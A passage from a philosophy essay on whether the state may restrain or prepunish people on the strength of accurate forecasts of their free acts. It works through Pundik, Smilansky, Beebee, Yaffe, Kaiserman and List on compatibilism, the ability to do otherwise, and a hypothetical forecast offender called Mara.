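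Pundik imagines a man called Stephen, whose skin is blotched from exposure to radiation that gives 80% of people exposed to it an irresistible urge to attack others. Someone has committed a violent act, and the prosecution offers the blotches as evidence that it was Stephen. If he has an unknown trait that combines with the radiation to make people violent, the blotches are good evidence that he did it, but he did not act freely and is not culpable. If he lacks the trait, the blotches are misleading. Pundik argues that a court should not use them to convict him in either case, and that much the same is true if the radiation's effect is truly random.

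Mara's 70% forecast looks very similar, and Pundik's view would supply the step missing from the disrespect charge. The forecast alone does not imply that she could not refrain, but if only unfree acts are predictable, it implies that her assault would be unfree, and officials who rely on it are treating her as if she had no choice.

But the charge gains less than it seems to. If the forecast is right, Mara would not be culpable for the assault, and she resembles another of Pundik's patients, Richard, whose radiation always produces the urge to attack. Pundik sees no problem in restraining Richard in hospital, since nobody there needs to assume that he acts freely. If Mara would act freely, the 70% is simply a mistake, and the objection to confining her is that the state is relying on a worthless number. Pundik leaves no room for the person the disrespect charge was meant to protect, who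 is both responsible and accurately forecast. (He sets aside acts whose culpability derives from earlier ones, such as dangerous driving after choosing to get drunk, so Kane's Mara might escape.)

His view also has implications that are hard to accept. He grants that a person who drinks coffee nearly every morning may not be doing so freely in the libertarian sense. By the same reasoning, the cashier whose employer is sure she won't rob the till tonight is not being honest freely, although Pundik might praise her for earlier choices that made her honest. Most people would rather say that upbringing and habit make some choices more likely without determining them.

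One of Pundik's arguments against that alternative concerns two assassins, one who hits 90% of the time and one who hits 50% of the time. The better assassin holds back because the worse one is about to fire. The worse one fires and kills the target. His shot caused the death even though it made the death less likely, so causing something can't just mean raising its probability. That is a fair point about the definition of causation, but it doesn't show that nothing can raise the probability of a free act.

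Pundik's main claim is about what criminal courts assume, not about what is true. His later paper, *Predictive Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2023), argues that criminal law should treat people as having unpredictable free will even if they don't. If the same policy governed preventive restraint, the state would have to ignore even very good forecasts about responsible people, which comes close to the presumption of harmlessness. The policy would need a moral defence, but it wouldn't require Mara's choice to be undetermined.

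Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, thinks that we can know what people will freely do even if their choices are undetermined. An undetermined choice always leaves some possibility that the person will choose otherwise, but he argues that if any possibility of error ruled out knowledge, we would know almost nothing. He could not even know that he has hands, since he might be a brain in a vat. On a popular alternative view, knowledge only has to be safe, meaning that a person knows something only if her belief is true in every *close* possibility in which she holds it. A possibility is close if it could easily have come about.

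His example is Algy, who has broken the speed limit on the same stretch of road every day for twenty years and regards speeding as part of who he is. The laws of nature may allow him to slow down tomorrow, but he would have to be a very different person to do it. That possibility is therefore remote, and a sheriff can know that Algy will speed. This seems right, since we often know how friends will vote.

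By this standard the assessors in version A do not know that Mara would attack, because she could easily be one of the thirty. In version B they might know it even if her decision is undetermined, provided that her refraining is as remote a possibility as Algy's slowing down. "Certain" would then have to mean that they know what she would do, even if there is some chance that she would do something else. Wisniewski would disagree, because he holds that libertarians must reject perfect prediction of free acts, even by Helen Beebee's imagined time traveller, since the future does not yet exist for anyone to visit. Kaiserman needs only the weaker claim that there are already facts about what people will do.

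The sheriff knows what Algy *will* do, but because the state confines Mara, the assessors must know what she *would* have done. If her choice would have been undetermined, it isn't obvious that there is any such fact, and the untossed coin raised the same problem. Some philosophers think the coin would have landed heads or would have landed tails, though nobody can tell which. Others think neither is true, only that it might have landed either way. A libertarian who takes the second view of Mara's choice has to reject version B as described, because the assessors can't know something that isn't true. One who thinks there is a fact about what she would have done can accept version B, but must also accept that the assessors can know that fact without denying that she could have refrained.

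## Whether determinism would permit punishment before the crime

Someone who believes Mara's choices are determined may still think the state should have waited to see what she did. Philosophers have argued about whether a compatibilist can say this, but mostly when discussing prepunishment, which means punishing people for a crime before they commit it. In the standard example the offender then commits the crime, whereas restraint is meant to prevent it. But one of the main objections to prepunishment is very close to the disrespect charge, and Saul Smilansky has argued that compatibilists cannot make that objection.

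### Algy's speeding ticket

Algy, the habitual speeder in Kaiserman's example, comes from a 1992 article by Christopher New, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Algy radios a policeman called Ben to say that he will speed the next day. Algy will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket now, but will flee the country if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben writes a ticket with the next day's date and takes it to Algy's house, where Algy's wife gives him a cheque. Ben cashes it immediately. At 10:31 the next morning, Algy speeds as he said he would.

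New thought that Ben might have done nothing wrong. Ryan Lake, in a 2010 paper on the dispute, explains that New found two principles behind the obvious complaint that Ben punished an innocent man. The first is that it is wrong to punish people for crimes they never commit. Almost everyone accepts this, and Ben has not broken it. The second is that it is wrong to punish people for crimes they have not committed *yet*, which New considered much less obvious. He compared punishment to paying for goods, which a customer can do before or after delivery. He suggested that perhaps only ignorance of the future prevents us from prepunishing people, though he granted that we may never overcome that ignorance.

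The bargain between Algy and Ben makes the story hard to judge. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, points out that Ben's conduct may seem acceptable only because Algy agreed to it, or because Ben had no other way of doing justice. Kaiserman also worries that a fine can look like a fee for permission to speed. In his version, Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for a night. Algy speeds the next morning, and for some reason Ben could not have punished him afterwards.

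Replying to New in 1994, Smilansky accepted that we might know beyond reasonable doubt that someone will commit a crime. But he objected that prepunishment does not respect the person's "moral personality", because the person can still refrain from committing the offence. The person has a "window of moral opportunity" until the crime happens.

In 1995 New answered that if we know Algy will not change his mind, giving him the chance is "no more than an empty gesture". In New's view, Ben acknowledges how Algy will use his capacity for moral choice, and so does not ignore it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), New also argued that Ben respects Algy more by taking his declared plan seriously than by hoping he will not carry it out. Yaffe agrees that it is patronizing to tell people who have made up their minds that they may feel differently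 later.

But New's answer assumes that the only reason to wait is to find out what Algy will do. The official who filled in Mara's ballot paper knew how she would vote and marked it that way, but he still wronged her. Unlike Mara, Algy still makes his own choice, and he chooses to speed, but he can no longer avoid the punishment by driving slowly. Laws against speeding normally give every driver that option, including drivers who will never take it, and it may have some value even for them.

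### Smilansky's argument against compatibilism

Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, turned his own reply to New into a problem for compatibilists. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that determinism is true and that we can predict what people will do with complete accuracy. We therefore know that Algy will speed tomorrow.
2. According to compatibilists, he will speed of his own free will and will deserve punishment for it.
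3. Respect for Algy gives us a reason to wait only if he might still change his mind.
4. It is already determined that he will not, and we know this, so compatibilists have no such reason to wait.
5. Compatibilists therefore have no principled objection to prepunishing him.
6. Common sense condemns prepunishment, because we must let a person who is still innocent decide, even at the last moment, not to commit the crime.
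7. If determinism is true, compatibilists must therefore reject part of common-sense morality, although they usually claim that determinism makes no moral difference.

Libertarians can reject step 4, since they think Algy's choice remains open until he makes it. Smilansky concludes that compatibilism is far more radical than its defenders admit. If he is right, a compatibilist also cannot object that the state denied Mara a chance to change her mind in version B, where she is certain to commit the assault unless someone stops her.

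Lake points out that step 4 could mean either that waiting is pointless because Algy *will not* change his mind or that it is pointless because he *cannot*.

On the first reading, many libertarians have the same problem. Robert Kane, for example, accepts that a settled character can determine a free and responsible act, so he could not tell Ben to wait if Algy's character has made him a confirmed speeder. Lake adds that even a libertarian who thinks every free act is undetermined might accept that there are already facts about what people will do. If a psychic reliably told Ben one of those facts, waiting would be just as pointless.

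On the second reading, the argument assumes that a determined person cannot do otherwise in the sense that matters. Many compatibilists think he can, for example because he would do otherwise if he chose to. They may be wrong, but Smilansky needs to show this. Lake notes that Smilansky later argued, in reply to another critic, that there is no point in giving people a chance we know they will not take. This suggests he mainly had the first reading in mind.

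### The traveller who saw the crime

Helen Beebee's objection in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism* (2008) relies on the first reading. She imagines that people have libertarian free will and cheap, reliable time machines. The police travel into the future, watch a man called Smith commit a crime, and come back to punish him in advance. Smith could still decide not to commit it, even in the libertarian sense of "could", but the police know that he won't. If knowing what Algy will do makes it pointless to wait, the same is true for Smith.

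Beebee therefore attributes the trouble to foreknowledge, not determinism. She admits that time travel is far-fetched but doubts that perfect prediction is much less so, since chaotic systems would prevent it in practice even in a deterministic world. To save his argument, Smilansky would have to show that, in a sense of "possible" that matters for prepunishment, foreknowledge is possible if determinism is true and impossible if it is false.

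Smilansky replied that if determinism is true, the real reason we may punish early is that "the crime, in a sense, is already there" (quoted in *Free Will and Preactions*), not that the crime is predictable. Presumably he means that if determinism is true, Algy's intention guarantees that he will speed, whereas a libertarian would say that the crime does not exist in any sense until Algy commits it.

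This reply separates the two cases, but it is hard to see how a crime can be "there" before anyone commits it. A burning fuse may guarantee an explosion that has not happened yet. And if a crime is already there once its causes guarantee it, then Wisniewski's objection in the same article seems right. Given determinism, those causes go back long before Algy formed his intention, so Ben had no more reason to wait for the intention than for the act. By this reasoning, Ben could have punished him in childhood. Smilansky could say that Algy must have made up his mind first, because until then he is not culpable for anything. But Algy can also make up his mind if libertarianism is true, so determinism would no longer be what justifies punishing him early.

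### Whether a future crime is actual

Yaffe rejects the idea that a determined crime is already there by appealing to what he calls the Actuality Principle, which is that it is just to punish a person for a crime only if the person actually commits it. New could accept this, since Algy does speed. But Yaffe asks whether a crime that lies in the future is actual *now*, and philosophers of time give three main answers:

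- Presentists think that only the present is actual. Past and future crimes are then equally non-actual.
- Four-dimensionalists think that past, present and future are all actual, much as distant places are as real as nearby ones.
- On the asymmetry view, the past and present are actual but the future is not, and events become actual as time passes.

If the asymmetry view is true, prepunishment breaks the principle but ordinary punishment does not. Determinism does not settle which view is true. It implies that the present state of the world and the laws of nature guarantee that Algy will speed, but an event can be guaranteed to happen without being actual yet. Yaffe therefore thinks Smilansky was mistaken to treat a determined crime as already actual, and that compatibilists and their opponents have exactly the same difficulty with prepunishment.

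Yaffe argues that judges do not know that the future is actual, though he does not claim to know that it isn't. Punishing Algy now therefore risks punishing him for something no more real than a crime he merely might have committed. If presentism is true, ordinary punishment has the same problem, since past crimes aren't actual either. Yaffe answers that judges can rely on the common-sense belief that the past is actual, but that common sense does not support the same belief about the future.

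Yaffe bases the principle on an idea he finds in Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German philosopher: a punishment is just only if the person receiving it is equipped to recognize that it is just. To do that, the person must be able to see the crime as their own. Yaffe's example is John McCain, who lost the 2008 American presidential election. McCain could truthfully say that he would have been president if he had won, but he would be delusional if he took pride in having won. Yaffe thinks people can likewise dread something they are going to do, but can't feel guilty about it until it actually happens.

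Yaffe's reply to Smilansky seems correct, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what is wrong with prepunishment. Suppose physicists persuaded everyone that four-dimensionalism is true. Few people would decide that Ben may jail Algy a day early. Most would probably still object that Algy hasn't done anything, meaning only that the offence comes after the punishment. If so, the order of events matters to them in itself, whatever the truth about time.

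### "Can" and the time machine

Kaiserman thinks that the word "can" misleads both sides. Following David Lewis, he holds that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. Algy cannot keep to the speed limit if we hold fixed the fact that he will speed, but he can if we hold fixed only some facts about his present situation, such as that his car has working brakes and that he knows how to use them. Kaiserman points out that Algy can keep to the limit in this second sense even if determinism is true. Smilansky needs only some sense in which Algy can refrain from speeding, and compatibilists can supply one.

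Kaiserman then argues that even if Algy can refrain, that does not make it wrong to punish him beforehand. Suppose Algy has a time machine that he will never use. In the same ordinary sense of "can", he can go back and burn his car, and so prevent offences he committed last year. Nobody would conclude that it is wrong to punish him for those offences. Smilansky therefore has to explain why an unused ability to prevent a crime should make punishment wrong before the crime but not after it.

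This is a good argument against resting everything on Algy's abilities. But a defender of the "window" can answer that Algy has already chosen to speed if the offence was last year, and has not yet done so if it is tomorrow. An unused time machine does not change that. This answer relies on Algy not having chosen yet, so it works equally well whether or not his choice is determined. Kaiserman lists eleven papers on what prepunishment means for compatibilism, among them Matthew Talbert's *Compatibilism, Common Sense, and Prepunishment*, and calls the focus on compatibilism "something of a red herring".

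### Objections that do not mention free will

The remaining replies to Smilansky are attempts to explain what is wrong with prepunishment without relying on anyone's ability to do otherwise. If one of them succeeds, compatibilists have a principled objection to prepunishment, and step 5 is false.

Stephen Kearns argued in 2008 that prepunishment might cause the crime it punishes. In Kaiserman's example, Jim imprisons Rosie for an assault she has not yet committed, which makes her so angry that she assaults him when he lets her out. Smilansky (2008), in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*, quotes Kearns's conclusion that prepunishment is so bizarre that "just about anybody" can resist it. According to Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, Smilansky granted that prepunishing someone in a case like Rosie's would be wrong. He limited his argument to people who fully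 intend to commit the offence and will do so whether or not we punish them first, so that the only alternative is to let the offence go unpunished.

Kearns argued in an earlier paper that even a perfect predictor might not know enough about the world to be sure that someone will offend whether or not they are punished first. But Kaiserman says he knows that the sun will rise tomorrow whether or not he eats a banana, and we could know in much the same way that a night in jail will not change Algy's driving. Kearns's objection explains why prepunishment would often be unwise, but it does not seem to cover every case.

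Michael Robinson made a simpler objection in 2010, which Shatsky sets out as two pairs of principles. According to the first pair, punishment is justified only if the person deserves it, and a person deserves punishment for a crime only if they committed it. According to the second, punishing someone partly means treating them as having committed a crime, and treating something as being a certain way is appropriate only if it *is* that way. Either pair rules out prepunishment, and a compatibilist can accept both.

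Robinson's examples are meant to show that being determined to have some status is not the same as already having it. Suppose it is determined that Jones will sell his house next year and then refuse to leave. The future buyer cannot throw him out now, because the house still belongs to Jones. Similarly, if it is determined that Jones's father will die of a heart attack in five years, Jones should not bury him tomorrow, because his father will still be alive.

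Shatsky defends Smilansky by arguing that we can treat a friend as someone who is going to die even though she is not dead. This is no exception to Robinson's principle, because she is someone who is going to die. By the same principle, Ben may treat Algy as someone who is going to speed, perhaps by watching the road. Shatsky also objects that the father's heart attack is not a crime, which misses the point of the comparison. He does better when he asks what we are waiting for if we know that Algy will speed. *On Smilansky's Defense of Prepunishment* (Lam 2016) likewise argues that nothing morally requires us to wait, because offenders in a compatibilist's universe will actually carry out what they intend and will be responsible for it. But Robinson answers that Algy does not deserve punishment until he has done something, and critics do not refute this by showing that Algy will certainly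 speed.

Kaiserman argues against the view that people can deserve punishment only after they commit a crime. He asks why people who have committed crimes should deserve punishment any more than people who will commit them. It seems that a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission can deserve honours before he goes, though many people would say he never deserved them if he backs out at the last minute. A security guard can apologize for a search before he carries it out. Kaiserman also draws on Shelly Kagan's view of desert, which holds that people should get what they deserve over their whole lives, regardless of the order of events.

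We can read both examples differently. We may honour the soldier on trust, much as an employer might pay a month's wages in advance, and take back the honours if he doesn't go. The guard's apology burdens nobody. It is much harder to accept that Algy deserves a night in prison today for something he hasn't done. But even if Kaiserman is right about desert, this does not help Smilansky's argument, because the examples do not depend on determinism. A libertarian who thinks that the soldier will freely choose to go on the mission can also think that he deserves honours now. Anyone, whatever their view of determinism, can therefore use Robinson's principle about desert to object to prepunishment, provided the principle is true.

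Other compatibilists appeal to what punishment is for. Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, explains our dislike of prepunishment by the theory that punishment is a form of communication, a theory that does not depend on whether determinism is true. On such a theory, the state punishes offenders partly to make them see that what they did was wrong. Lake similarly suggests that someone who has not yet committed a crime can hardly find a punishment for it reasonable, since from his point of view it is still up to him whether the crime will happen.

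Kaiserman replies that we can regret something we are about to do. He imagines that Ben's prepunishment makes Algy meet the victims of road accidents and realize that speeding is wrong. Algy is sincerely sorry, but he knows that one day he will be running late and will speed anyway. This is psychologically possible, but Ben's message to Algy is strange. Telling Algy before he speeds that speeding would be wrong normally means asking him not to do it, and Ben can't sincerely ask that while jailing him for having failed to listen.

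Prepunishment also deters poorly. Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, imagines a company that lets its employees take their own wages from a vault on Fridays. Each Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them. An employee who reaches the vault on Friday knows that she can no longer be penalised for what she does there, so the threat of prepunishment gives her no reason to be honest. The company would therefore fire everyone who would have stayed honest only for fear of being caught. The threat of punishment afterwards gives people a reason to obey the law when they are deciding whether to break it.

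Greene's argument applies to a system that has given up ordinary punishment. Kaiserman considers one that keeps it and prepunishes only people it could not catch later. Suppose potential murderers fall into four groups of equal size: those the state could punish either before or after the crime, only before, only after, or not at all. Without prepunishment, half of them would be punished. With it, three-quarters would. Someone about to pull the trigger knows that the state has not prepunished him, so he is not in the "only before" group, and his chance of punishment is two in three, which is still higher than a half. Kaiserman admits that the state could frighten him just as well by sending letters to the people in the "only before" group, since he would know that he hadn't received one. He thinks prepunishment might still discourage people from doing things that lead to crime later. A compatibilist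 and a libertarian can use these arguments equally well.

### What common sense says

Smilansky's argument also depends on step 6, the claim that common sense condemns prepunishment, which Beebee doubts. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to prepare for an act of terrorism. She thinks it is at least as natural to see these laws as a way of stopping the murder or the attack as to see them as punishing people for their intentions and preparations. If the laws are there to stop the crime, the intentions and preparations matter only because they let prosecutors know what would otherwise happen.

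Shatsky reports that Smilansky accepted punishment for conspiracy but denied that this was prepunishment in his sense, because the state does not hold a conspirator responsible as it would if the murder had already taken place. Smilansky seems to have the stronger argument. If preparations mattered only as evidence, a court could convict someone who had made none, provided it had equally good evidence of another kind, such as an extremely accurate risk score. Hardly anyone would accept a conviction for conspiracy on that basis.

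In 2014 Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter published experiments in which people read about future brain-imaging technology that could perfectly predict every decision from earlier brain activity. Most participants still thought that the people in the story had free will and were responsible for what they did, unless the technology could also be used to manipulate their decisions. This suggests that step 2, which grants a perfectly predictable Algy free will, is closer to ordinary opinion than a libertarian might expect. We can't infer from this whether people would be willing to punish him a day early.

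### From punishment to restraint

Unlike Algy's crime, Mara's never happens. Kaiserman does not count preventive detention as prepunishment, because there is no crime for it to punish. Smilansky and Beebee use the word more widely, to include penalties that stop the crime. On either usage, if the state claimed to be *punishing* Mara for the assault, it would be doing something worse than Ben did, because Algy does go on to commit his offence.

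But the state does not claim that Mara deserves to be confined, so most of the replies to Smilansky do not help her. Robinson's principles concern what people deserve, Wringe's theory concerns what punishment communicates, and the Actuality Principle applies only to punishment. Yaffe explains that preventing a crime can be a reason to restrain someone, but not to punish them for that crime. He adds that restraint is easier to justify when the crime is about to happen. Lake goes further and writes that if we can prevent the crime, "then by all means we should". A compatibilist can therefore refuse to prepunish Algy without objecting to confining Mara.

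Kaiserman's defence of prepunishment does not justify confining Mara either. He considers a theory on which wrongdoers acquire a duty to bear costs to protect other people. Algy does not have this duty yet, because he can still refrain and ought to. Kaiserman nevertheless thinks that others may sometimes impose the cost early. If V knows that B will punch him tomorrow, V may pull B in front of himself today to block someone else's punch. This argument works only if B will in fact do wrong. If the state confines Mara, she never commits the assault and so never acquires the duty.

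Smilansky's "window" fits Mara better than it fits Algy. After Ben has punished him, Algy still gets to decide whether to speed, while Mara does not get to decide about the assault. New's answer also changes, because leaving Mara free would not be an empty gesture. She would make a decision that she otherwise cannot make, and somebody would be hurt as a result. The officials therefore have a much stronger reason not to wait than Ben had, but their reason is that waiting is dangerous rather than pointless.

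Beebee's time traveller cannot help those officials. If the traveller has seen Mara commit the assault, Mara will commit it, and any attempt to stop her will fail. If the officials succeed in stopping Mara, there was no assault for the traveller to see. The officials need to know what Mara *would* do if they left her alone. Wisniewski imagines a "supercalculator" that models possible histories as well as the actual one. To find out, the officials would remove their own intervention from the model, run it again, and see whether she commits the assault.

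The machine would work only in a deterministic world, where the starting conditions and the laws of nature settle what happens in each run. Determinism makes a difference here, despite Beebee's argument. If it is true, there is a definite answer to what Mara would have done, so a compatibilist who believes in determinism can't reject version B as incoherent, as some libertarians can.

Such a compatibilist has to say what Mara loses when the state prevents a choice whose outcome it already knows. She might say that Mara loses the chance to use a real ability to refrain, but then she must explain how someone whose choices are determined can have that ability. Or she might say that the decision belonged to Mara, as her vote did, and that an official's knowledge of the outcome does not entitle him to take it from her. That answer does not depend on whether determinism is true, but the compatibilist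 must still explain why Mara's claim to make the decision should outweigh the safety of the person she would attack.

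## How a determined person could still be able to do otherwise

A compatibilist who says that confinement stops Mara from using her ability to refrain must explain how she can have that ability if determinism is true. Suppose determinism is true, the state leaves her free in version B, and on Friday night she hits the man who humiliated her. The distant past and the laws of nature guaranteed the blow, so according to the Consequence Argument she never had a choice about it. Compatibilists have tried in at least four ways to show that someone in her position could still have held back.

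### If she had chosen to

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "could have" contains a hidden "if". On this conditional analysis, "Mara could have refrained" means that she would have refrained if she had chosen to. To test this, we imagine a situation as much like the real one as possible in which she does choose to hold back, and ask what happens next. Nobody was forcing her arm, so she would have kept her hands at her sides. The claim is true even though determinism ruled out that choice, because it is only about what would have followed if she had made it.

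In a passage that List (2022) quotes in *Mechanical Choices*, Moore admits that his theory is only that a different choice would have led to a different act, and that it leaves open whether anyone was able to choose differently.

The main objection to the conditional analysis is that some people cannot choose differently. List's example is a drug addict for whom trying to resist is too hard. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, but we wouldn't normally say that he could have resisted. If Mara had a similar compulsion to hit people, the analysis would wrongly imply that she could have refrained.

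*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011) adapts a logical version of this objection from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose that Mara does not try to refrain, and that if she does not try, she cannot refrain. These premises imply that she cannot refrain, but they leave open whether she would refrain if she tried. So "she can refrain" and "she would refrain if she tried" cannot mean the same thing.

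The legal philosopher Michael Moore replied in 2020 by adding another conditional that must be true of Mara: if her desire to refrain had been strong enough, she would have chosen to refrain. Presumably this is false of the addict. List objects that both conditionals could be true of Mara even if she could not have wanted to refrain, because the nearest situation in which she wants to might be one in which the universe began differently. List concedes that compatibilists of this kind will see nothing wrong with that, and that his objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions.

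The phrase "badly enough" may be a bigger problem, because it sets no limit on how strong the wish can be. If his wish to resist were strong enough, the addict too would probably choose to resist. A compatibilist could answer by considering only wants that ordinary reasons might produce. For example, Mara would have held back if a police officer had been standing beside her, but an addict with a strong craving might not.

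### Lewis on breaking the laws of nature

Determinism implies that if Mara had held back, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. David Lewis accepted this in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" but argued that it does not make her unable to hold back.

Lewis's argument relies on his theory of what would have happened if things had gone differently, which *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee, 2003) explains. In the possible world most like ours in which Mara holds back, everything is the same until shortly before the blow. Then something tiny happens that our laws rule out, such as a few extra neurons firing and reminding her that she could lose her job. After that, everything follows our laws again, and she walks away. Lewis calls the tiny event a "divergence miracle". It breaks the laws of our world but not those of the imagined one, since nothing that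 happens in a world can break that world's laws.

Lewis can then distinguish two kinds of ability, which Beebee calls weak and strong:

- A weak ability is the ability to do something such that, if you did it, a law would have been broken, but not by your act or by anything it caused.
- A strong ability is the ability to do something that would itself break a law, or cause something else to break one.

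Lewis thinks nobody has the strong ability it would take to throw a stone faster than light, but walking away would take only a weak ability. The Consequence Argument assumes that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature. Lewis accepts this premise if it means that we lack strong abilities, but the argument's conclusion follows only if we also lack weak ones.

Beebee objects that Lewis cannot keep the miracle separate from what the person does. She imagines herself at an auction, where a rival has just bid slightly more than her limit, and she decides not to raise her hand. If she had raised it, the miracle might have been her decision to do so. Her ability to make that decision would then be a strong one, even though it is a completely ordinary ability. Likewise, the miracle in Mara's case might have been her decision to walk away.

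Lewis had claimed that the miracle would not be any act of his. He reasoned that he did not actually raise his hand, so in the imagined history he could not begin to raise it until that history had diverged from the real one. But as Beebee points out, the miracle did not actually happen either. If every event that did not actually happen needed an earlier miracle, that miracle would need one before it, and so on forever. Lewis also noted that the histories might have diverged in several ways, so no particular miracle definitely would have occurred. But he admitted that in some possible worlds, one way would clearly take less of a miracle than the others.

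Beebee traces the problem to what laws of nature are. If laws only describe regularities in what happens, they don't constrain anyone, and Lewis has no reason to rule out strong abilities. If laws do constrain what happens, it is hard to see how we could have even weak abilities. A compatibilist who thinks laws are only regularities might accept that an ordinary decision sometimes takes a strong ability, though Mara still couldn't throw anything faster than light. But Beebee thinks that laws, by their nature, limit what we can do, and many people would agree with her.

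Lewis's distinction also answers only an argument that Mara could not refrain, while a compatibilist needs to establish that she could. A few extra neurons firing might have made the addict resist too. Lewis seems to have been working on the missing part. In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss an outline, found after his death in 2001, in which someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", which presumably means something that would still prevent the act if circumstances were a little different. A compulsion might count as an obstacle to Mara's refraining, but determinism alone presumably would not. In a later abstract, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee also looks to abilities for the solution and suggests that Lewis's view needs a broadly conditional account of them.

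### Abilities as dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and it may never show. Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, think abilities are like this. Roughly, Mara is able to refrain if she is disposed to refrain when she tries to, in suitable circumstances. Determinism does not prevent an undropped glass from being fragile, so on this view it need not prevent Mara from having self-control on the night she fails to use it.

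This account can handle cases that are awkward for the conditional analysis. Something may mask a disposition, as packing material does when it keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Or a disposition may be "finkish", which means that it vanishes whenever it is put to the test. Suppose a device in Mara's brain would destroy her self-control the instant she tried to use it. She would fail to refrain if she tried, but she has self-control until then. We can get the right answer by asking what would happen if she tried and the features of her brain that give her self-control stayed as they are.

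But if a person can keep an ability while something masks it, having the ability may not be enough for responsibility. List describes a pianist who can usually play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition. The pianist still has the disposition to play well, yet can do little to play better at that moment. List agrees with the philosopher Ann Whittle that the dispositional account describes a "global" ability, which is not the freedom responsibility requires. Mara may have kept her temper hundreds of times, but humiliation may have masked her self-control on Friday, so we would still need to know whether she could have held back then.

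A defender can reply that a general ability was never supposed to be enough. Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher, argued in 1978 that people do something freely only if they have both the ability and the opportunity not to do it. The opportunity requirement works well for a pianist who has no piano, but less well for stage fright, since the pianist at the audition does have one. As List points out, Kenny also explains opportunity partly by what a person could do if he wanted to, and that brings back the problem of the addict.

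Perhaps the best reply is that self-control comes in degrees. Someone who loses her temper only after hours of torment has much more self-control than someone who loses it at every slight. We could then ask whether Mara had enough self-control to withstand the kind of provocation she met on Friday. The answer does not depend on whether determinism is true, though there may be no exact line between "could have held back" and "could not".

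### List's agential possibility

List thinks these accounts make the ability to do otherwise too weak. When we say that Mara could have refrained, we mean that refraining was possible for her, and he claims that this can be true even under determinism. He defends this view in a 2014 paper in *Noûs* and a 2019 book. It rests on a distinction between what is physically possible and what is "agentially" possible, meaning possible for a person as psychology describes her, with her beliefs, desires and surroundings.

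A simplified example shows how physical events can be determined while a person's psychological state leaves more than one action open. Suppose that Mara and her surroundings can be in only four physical states, numbered 1 to 4. At the psychological level there are only two states, one in which she has not hit the man and one in which she has. In physical states 1 and 2 she has not hit him. Her anger, her doubts and the insults she has heard are the same in both, and only the positions of a few atoms differ. Under the laws of nature, each physical state leads to exactly one next state.

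| Physical state now | Psychological state now | Next physical state | Next psychological state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has not hit him | 1 | Has not hit him |
| 2 | Has not hit him | 3 | Has hit him |
| 3 | Has hit him | 4 | Has hit him |
| 4 | Has hit him | 4 | Has hit him |

The physical system is deterministic. If Mara starts in state 1, she never hits the man, and if she starts in state 2, she hits him at the next step. But at the psychological level, "has not hit him" can be followed by either hitting him or still not hitting him. Even someone who knew all the laws could not work out what she would do from her psychological state alone. Suppose she started in state 2 and hit the man. Holding back was also possible given her psychological state, so on List's view she could have held back.

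One might object that the second possibility only reflects our ignorance of where the atoms are. List replies that it would be arbitrary to treat the physical level as the only one at which things are really possible or impossible. He points out that a higher temperature raises the probability of a thunderstorm even if every air molecule moves deterministically. Researchers in the human sciences also have to assume that people have options. For example, we can't explain why someone kept an appointment without assuming that she could have missed it. List thinks that if our best explanations of behaviour depend on people having options, and nothing else in science rules options out, we should believe in them, much as we believe in electrons.

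If List is right, the 70% in version A could be a real chance at the level of Mara's psychology, even if physics is deterministic. In version B, whether she could refrain depends on why the assault is certain. If the assessors found that she was in physical state 2, or if they know her character very well, List can say that she will attack although she could refrain. In List's view, even Martin Luther could have recanted, though only by betraying his own values. But if the laws of psychology left Mara only one possible course of action, then by List's standard she could not refrain.

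In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright challenges List with a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. The machine is deterministic, but if we leave each atom's exact path out of the description, either light can follow a firing. Suppose a detector measures one atom's velocity and shows that it will go through. Wright finds it very hard to believe that the green light could still come on this time, yet List's account seems to imply that it could. Similarly, once we learn that Mara is in state 2, it may no longer seem true that she can hold back.

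*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) raises the related objection that List gets two possible successors only by leaving out which physical state Mara was in. If we hold fixed the whole physical past and the laws, only one future remains. List has therefore stopped holding either the past or the laws fixed. Earlier compatibilists did this openly, but List does not defend it. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism also rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency.

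List answered Wright in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agency, so we should settle questions about it there. Wright replied that a theory can explain what people do without justifying it. An anthropologist might need to mention people's beliefs about the gods to explain an ancient ritual, but this wouldn't show that the ritual was justified. Likewise, the human sciences may need to refer to options to explain Mara's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that having such options is enough to make her blameworthy. Wright's reply seems right. List has identified a real sense in which Mara could refrain, but an incompatibilist can still say that responsibility requires more.

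The luck objection also applies at the psychological level. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, supposes that a psychological description includes all of a person's reasons. If Mara's reasons favour walking away but she might still hit the man, she might act against all her reasons. That possibility would give her less control.

List and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, had already argued that free will requires both an open alternative and that the person intentionally endorse what she does. Mara could then have two options while endorsing only one. Kokko asks whether she might still take the option she does not endorse. If so, it is a matter of luck whether she acts freely. If not, her psychology determines what she does after all.

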